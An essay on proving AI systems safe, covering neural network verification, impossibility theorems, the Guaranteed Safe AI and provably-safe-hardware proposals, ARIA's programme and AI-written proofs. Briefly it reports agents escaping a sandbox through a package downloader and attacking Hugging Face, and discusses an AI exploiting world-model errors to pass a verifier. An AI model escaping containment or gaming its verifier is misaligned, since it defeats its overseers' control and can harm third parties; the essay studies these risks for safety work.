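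The claim that a gate controller maximises expected utility becomes meaningful if someone restricts what the utility can depend on. Suppose it depends only on whether the gate is open and whether a storm comes. The difference in expected utility between holding the water and opening the gate is then a straight-line function of the storm probability p, so the better action can change at most once as p rises. A controller that holds the water below 5%, opens the gate from 5% to 50%, and holds the water again above 50% changes action twice, so it doesn't maximise any such utility function unless the function makes both actions equally good at every forecast. The claim can now be false, so a proof of it would be informative.

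For a large network, it would help to also require that the criterion be short. The utility function that rewards π(h) contains a complete copy of the system's behaviour, so it can't predict anything we couldn't learn from the system itself. The original controller's table of four utilities fits on two lines and accounts for its choice at all 101 whole-percentage forecasts. But a short criterion can still be wrong. Both goals in the coin game are short, and researchers could tell them apart only by testing the agent on levels where they conflict.

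A stronger addition would be to identify the goal inside the network. Researchers would need to find the part that predicts the results of each action and the part that ranks those results, and then prove that the network outputs the action with the top-ranked result. They would also need evidence that they had labelled the parts correctly. For example, if some internal signals seemed to encode the coin's position as the agent's target, they could change those signals and see whether the agent ran somewhere else. Such a proof would resemble the decision proofs of Dennis and colleagues, except that researchers would have to discover the beliefs and goals that Dennis's programmers write down.

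### Proofs about a network's responses

Most existing proofs about neural networks concern only their inputs and outputs. A typical example is a proof of robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image changes how the network classifies it.

A very small network shows how the proofs work. Its input x is between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, another outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the simplest bound on the total is 2, which is too high. The verifier then splits the infinitely many possible inputs into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1. However, every unit may need a split,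 so a network with 300 units could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The best tools calculate tighter bounds so that they need fewer splits.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 such tools performed on networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. These are some of its results:

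| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The VGGNet16 result is impressive, but each of the 18 properties concerns changes to one image, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The tool did worse on the transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformers tested were about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier.

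AI companies rarely publish the size of their strongest models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 4,900 times as many as VGGNet16 and nearly nine million times as many as the largest of these transformers.

Language models are also difficult to verify because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. Verifiers for images avoid this by examining the network's internals and working with ranges of brightness. A verifier for language would need a set of texts with a similarly simple structure, such as all texts that match a pattern.

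The sentence classifiers show how far current methods are from this. One of them detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input, so it does not verify the conversion, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence would produce.

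The verifiers also belong to the trusted base. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. On the vision transformers, ACT, a lower-ranked tool, reported proofs of all 200 properties. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't yet check a reported proof this way. The vision transformer problems also include few or no false properties that would expose a faulty tool. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

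Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe one that classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, alpha-beta-CROWN proved that the network's answer is right and stays right even if every pixel changes by up to two steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Networks trained only for accuracy get more than 95% of these photographs right, but tiny changes can usually fool them. AI is also speeding up the work. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, which settled 3,108 problems, built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

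### Proofs that use a network's internal workings

Understanding how a network works can make a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, with 8,320 parameters each, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks are right for 99.92% of inputs. A computer can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, but each extra number in the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

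Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out. Gross and colleagues studied networks that pick the largest number in a sequence. They found that these networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copy the numbers with the most weight. For the sequence 12, 40, 41, 7, a network gives 41 about 3.4 times as much weight as 40 and almost ignores the others, so it outputs 41. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use these facts to check far fewer sequences than all the possible ones, such as only those with at most three different numbers, and assume the worst case for whatever remains.

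| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Uses part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proved accuracy falls because the explanation leaves out many small irregularities in the weights. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't account for them individually has to allow for the worst possible combination. Suppose the right answer leads by 7 points, and ten irregularities each add or subtract 1 point at random. The network will be right about 99% of the time, but a proof that allows for a loss of 10 points can't guarantee that it will be right. Such errors can grow quickly as they pass through more parts of a network, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key challenge for the method. DeepSeek-V3 has about 80 million times as many parameters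 as one of their networks.

These proofs are still about behaviour, since they establish how often the network is right and not what it is trying to do. But the method could help researchers search for a goal inside a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a more faithful explanation supports a better bound or a shorter proof. If researchers claimed to have found an agent's goal, they could measure how much of its behaviour they could prove from that claim.

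### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some people doubt that proofs about advanced AI are possible even in principle, and they often cite Rice's theorem. The theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on the function a program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

A similar argument shows that no procedure can decide whether any given program is safe. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P in isolation and then does something forbidden if P finishes. The new program is safe exactly when P never finishes. A procedure that could decide whether any given program is safe could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

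The result is about a single procedure that handles every program. Kang and Kim stress that it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that only ever holds the gate open never closes it. They recommend designing a system to have a safety proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. They also prove that an AI that suggests candidate proofs can't remove the limit, although a better one will find more proofs in the time available.

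The theorem is less relevant to a single response from a neural network. A network that classifies an image performs a fixed number of steps on a finite input, so it always finishes, and a computer could in principle check every input, though this would take too much computation in practice. An agent that repeatedly calls a network and runs its own programs is closer to the general case. Its computer has finite memory, so its safety is decidable in principle, but even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, too many to check individually.

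Putting an unproved agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone must then prove that the agent can't escape. Kang and Kim give the example of OpenAI agents that escaped a tested sandbox in July 2026 through the component that downloaded software packages, then attacked the company Hugging Face.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which ones may run. Its rulebook accepts a program only with a certificate that a machine can check. The paper proves that if a rulebook never accepts an unsafe program, it must leave out some safe ones. For a rulebook of n bits, one of the omitted programs is only about n bits long, and it works like this:

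1. It searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept as proof of its own safety.
2. If it finds one, it does something forbidden.

If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would have accepted an unsafe program. A sound rulebook cannot do that, so there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can prove this and add the program to a longer rulebook, but the longer rulebook would omit a different safe program.

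A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation until the limit. But a gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs, because a program can run the gatekeeper's check on itself and then do the opposite of what the check predicts. Moser and colleagues' proof about self-improvement uses this kind of argument. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare, although an AI could write them to cause trouble. The gatekeeper can still protect itself by refusing every program without a certificate. It will refuse some harmless programs, which is acceptable as long as it can certify the ones people need.

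*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) encodes each input to an AI system, together with the system's output and the policy it must follow, as a string x. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, a sound formal theory can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has Kolmogorov complexity greater than n".

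To see why, suppose the theory could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A short program could search through the theory's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and then print x. Writing down the number 1,000,000 takes only about 20 bits, so unless the rest of the program were enormous, the whole program would be far shorter than a million bits. But x is supposed to have no program that short.

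The theorem only prevents the theory from proving that a case is both compliant and highly complex, so it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above any given complexity. Suppose a policy requires the output to end with the command "brake", and the output x is a million random bits of sensor data followed by that command. A verifier can prove that x complies by reading the last word. It can't prove that the sensor data is incompressible, but certifying compliance doesn't require that proof.

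## Proposals to prove that general AI is safe

The impossibility theorems don't rule out designing a particular system so that engineers can prove it safe. Two groups of researchers want to do this for general AI, which can act in almost any domain. Both want to prove properties of outcomes, because a guarantee that a powerful AI follows its own criterion is of little use if the criterion leads to disaster.

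### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs three components:

- a world model, which predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those predictions are;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, by a proof or by an upper limit on the probability of harm.

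For the reservoir gate, the world model could describe the rain, the river and the gate's motor. The specification could limit the chance of the water passing the ten-metre mark to less than 1 in 10,000 in any year. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose such limits by collective deliberation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, they require it to allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

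They rank the ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
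| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
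| 6 | | Handwritten and comprehensive | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 6 verifier would eventually find every failure, but after running it for a week, nobody would know how many failures it had missed.

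The top level for world models requires a guarantee that holds in every possible world, which limits its usefulness. The gate jams in some of those worlds, so no controller can keep the town dry in all of them. The guarantee can only cover the controller's own outputs, for instance that it never sends the command to close the gate after an operator presses "stop".

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. If the AI proposes the gate's schedule for the next 24 hours, the verifier needs a proof about that schedule, and such a proof is much simpler than one about billions of weights. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's beliefs or goals. Even if the AI wanted to flood the town, the verifier would reject the schedule as long as the world model predicted the flood.

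This is an advantage over a decision proof. But such an AI would have a reason to search for schedules that pass only because the model is wrong, and the optimizer's curse can make it more likely to choose them even when it means no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law creates a similar problem for specifications that use a measurable proxy for harm.

They also suggest that each approval should expire. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99.76% for a day but about 42% for a year. Approving a new plan every day doesn't improve the yearly figure by itself, because 365 such days also come to about 42%. Daily approval helps if people or runtime monitors notice between approvals that the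 model is wrong and correct it. Some systems, such as a moving car, can't simply stop when an error is found, so they also need a trustworthy backup controller.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a world model will often be easier to understand than an AI that acts well in that world, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong chess player. They accept that this may vary between domains. The chess comparison gives less support to their expectation for rivers and economies, because nobody has written down the full rules of either.

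### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make a stronger claim. They argue that proof is probably the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI) and avoid human extinction. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, typically by training neural networks.
2. AI rewrites these as ordinary code that carries a proof that it meets its specification.
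3. Under a global industry standard, powerful computers check the proof and refuse to run code without one.

They call such computers "provably compliant hardware". Other machines would be controlled in the same way, so a DNA synthesiser wouldn't operate and a drone wouldn't fly without a proof of safety. The controls would apply first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

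The deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. They hope that tools for interpreting networks will extract what the networks have learned without loss of performance. They admit that this extraction may require AGI, in which case the plan could come too late.

Checking the proofs is the easy part. One checker for the Metamath system is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, as long as it didn't write the checker.

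Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the only path to safe general AI relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if a claim is true in every situation that satisfies certain axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

This inference doesn't always hold. If the axioms describe the gate's program but leave out its motor, they don't imply that the town stays dry, because they are also true of a gate with a broken motor. But an adversary can't exploit this gap if the real motor works and nobody can reach it. In other cases, a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find.

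Tegmark and Omohundro also write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". But a proof shows that something is impossible only if its axioms are true. Rowhammer attacks, for example, can violate properties that have been proved about an operating system, because the proofs rely on false assumptions about memory.

They describe one such attack, in which a hidden capacitor on a chip gains charge whenever a rare instruction runs, until it opens a back door. Their list of unsolved problems includes limiting the errors in hardware models, building provably valid sensors and proving that a device will detect every physically possible attack. A device could erase its secret keys when it detects tampering, but an attacker could then disable it by triggering the detector.

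They suggest starting with simple specifications, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Even a system that meets this specification can be insecure. They report that for 15 years the code that protected US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. A system with that code could satisfy the specification, because anyone who typed eight zeros would have valid credentials.

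The two proposals treat the four bridging premises as follows:

| Premise | Guaranteed Safe AI | Provably safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is sound | Tries to establish it with a small checker | Tries to establish it with a small checker |
| The machine executes the proved procedure | Mostly keeps it as an assumption | Tries to prove it, using special hardware |
| The world model is accurate enough | Keeps it, but allows for uncertainty and adds monitors | Keeps it, and expects precise models of physical and social systems |
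| The criterion matches what people want | Keeps it, with audits and public deliberation | Keeps it, with AI helping people to write specifications |

### Whether the proofs can reach the physical world

In 2024 critics objected that both proposals promise far more than formal methods can deliver, because proofs are about symbols. Engineers used a formal tool to check part of the Perseverance Mars rover's landing computer, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Removing every software fault would lower the failure rate from about 50% to only about 40%.

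Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is right, but some strategies need fewer assumptions. A road test uses real tyres on a real road, so its result doesn't depend on equations for friction, though it covers only the conditions that came up during the test.

They also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is much weaker, because a verifier has to deal with every plan the AI might propose, while an attacker has to predict the results of only one. The AI's own world model may also be a black box that nobody can audit.

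The objection is strongest for biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one application, an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Predicting from physics whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus inside a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell with 2 billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Society is no easier to model, since even a true statement from a chatbot may mislead people when someone repeats it out of context.

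Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, which are the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Engineers also have good models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some scientists are writing their models in Lean. This answers the claim that the laws are unknown, but it doesn't show that anyone can calculate what those laws imply for a patient. Engineers take many of the numbers in their models from experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

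A better defence is to choose a property that takes little biology to prove. A DNA synthesiser could refuse to make any sequence that closely matches an entry in a list of known pathogens. Sequences are strings of letters, so engineers could prove that the synthesiser's software does this without modelling the human body. They would still have to assume that the list covers everything dangerous, and a new pathogen could make that assumption false. Allowing only sequences on an approved list would be safer but would block a lot of research.

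The critics also doubt that anyone can measure the world precisely enough to start such a calculation. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain at that level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Conservative models often need far less data. If a car's sensor may be wrong by up to a metre, the controller can subtract a metre from every reading, and the braking proof still holds. This fixed correction is enough because the error doesn't grow. In an unstable system, where errors might double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about ten days. The objection therefore applies to systems such as the weather over long periods, but not to brakes.

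Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people conservatively too, with a world model that lets each person do anything within a certain range, so that the verifier has to check every possibility. This doesn't require brain scans, but if the range is realistic, few useful plans may pass the check, as with a self-driving car in traffic.

Even a perfect proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser can't inspect every transistor, and a chatbot's user can't see which program is running on the company's server. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proof certificates would let parties cooperate with minimal trust, which they compare to the verification of nuclear treaties. But a certificate can't show that the machine in use is the one it describes, so the critics are right that someone would also have to inspect the hardware.

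Omohundro's most convincing reply is that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones for verification. He focuses on the narrower goal of protecting software, cryptography and hardware against specified kinds of attack. Such proofs are realistic for many properties of a single program, such as never writing outside its own memory.

It is much harder to prove that a program will never harm anything else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on another continent, so the proof would need a model of that server. An AI could also build or use machines outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro accepts that this could be a huge problem.

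### ARIA's change of direction

Since 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme that tries to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. He planned to demonstrate AI with quantitative guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

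In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for this purpose and moved the money to general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, on physical applications, and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI than as a general chatbot, but rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

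ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for such work, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. A separate team will use AI tools to attack the products. In August 2026 ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that Dalrymple (2023) defined, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The move did not affect active funding. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

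Success is easier in cybersecurity because much of a program's environment is also software, which engineers can describe exactly. In HACMS, a US military research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software can resist hackers, but it doesn't show that a helicopter running it won't crash.

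In some narrow domains, researchers have both modeled a physical system and proved outcomes in it. For example, Teuber and colleagues proved that two collision-avoidance networks were safe when the other aircraft was in level flight. An ARIA project on the supply of medicines has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the supply chain, and its team is working with companies to build and test the resulting tools. Neither example comes close to a proof about an AI that can act in any domain.

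### What cheap proofs change

The critics of 2024 accepted that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling the world and writing specifications. Finding proofs about ordinary programs has since become much easier.

*VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 programming problems, divides verified programming into writing the code, the specification and the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 82% in Dafny.

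A year later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about the 1,007 programs in another benchmark, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per proof. In May, the benchmark's creators had reported a best result of 13.95% of problems solved on the first attempt. The new system's makers tested it themselves, and the comparison favors it because it used Lean instead of Verus and could revise its proofs. But even with Verus, Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest proofs.

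Language models have been worse at writing specifications than at writing code. The benchmark paper *VeriContest* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from 97.51% of the descriptions but correct specifications from 57.16%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 95.43% and 27.24%.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on 500 real problems in existing software. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of them without a specification and 95.1% with a correct formal one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. They typically described only part of the required behaviour.

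One of these problems is that software for drawing graphs sometimes cuts off part of a plot. The correct specification requires a frame that contains every point and touches the outermost ones. Without the second condition, a program could draw a frame a kilometre wide and still provably meet the specification. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) likewise finds, in tests with C, Java, Rust and Python, that checking a program against an AI's own specification can miss failures.

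These results come from models older than Opus 5.5, so current models may write better specifications. AI can also help people check specifications. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors try to write faulty programs that satisfied each specification, which is a good way to find missing conditions. They accept, though, that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches what someone meant.

This could make reviewing theorem statements much more expensive than proving them. The proofs in the main run by Serbanuta and colleagues cost $1,792 in total. If an expert spent an hour on each of the 1,325 theorem statements at $100 an hour, the review would cost $132,500, about 74 times as much. Ammann likewise says of ARIA's programme that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit.

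World models are also slow to check because the evidence has to come from observing the world. The gate's engineers would need about 300 storms without a miss to be 95% confident that the forecast misses fewer than 1% of storms. At ten storms a year, that would take 30 years unless they have suitable old records. An AI could write a new model of the river in minutes, but testing it on future storms would take just as long.

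Producing proofs quickly can still make a bad model less dangerous. If a monitor detects that a car's brakes are weaker than specified in the model, engineers may soon be able to correct the model and get a new proof the same day, when they might once have waited months. They can also remove assumptions one at a time and retry the proof to find out which ones they most need to test.
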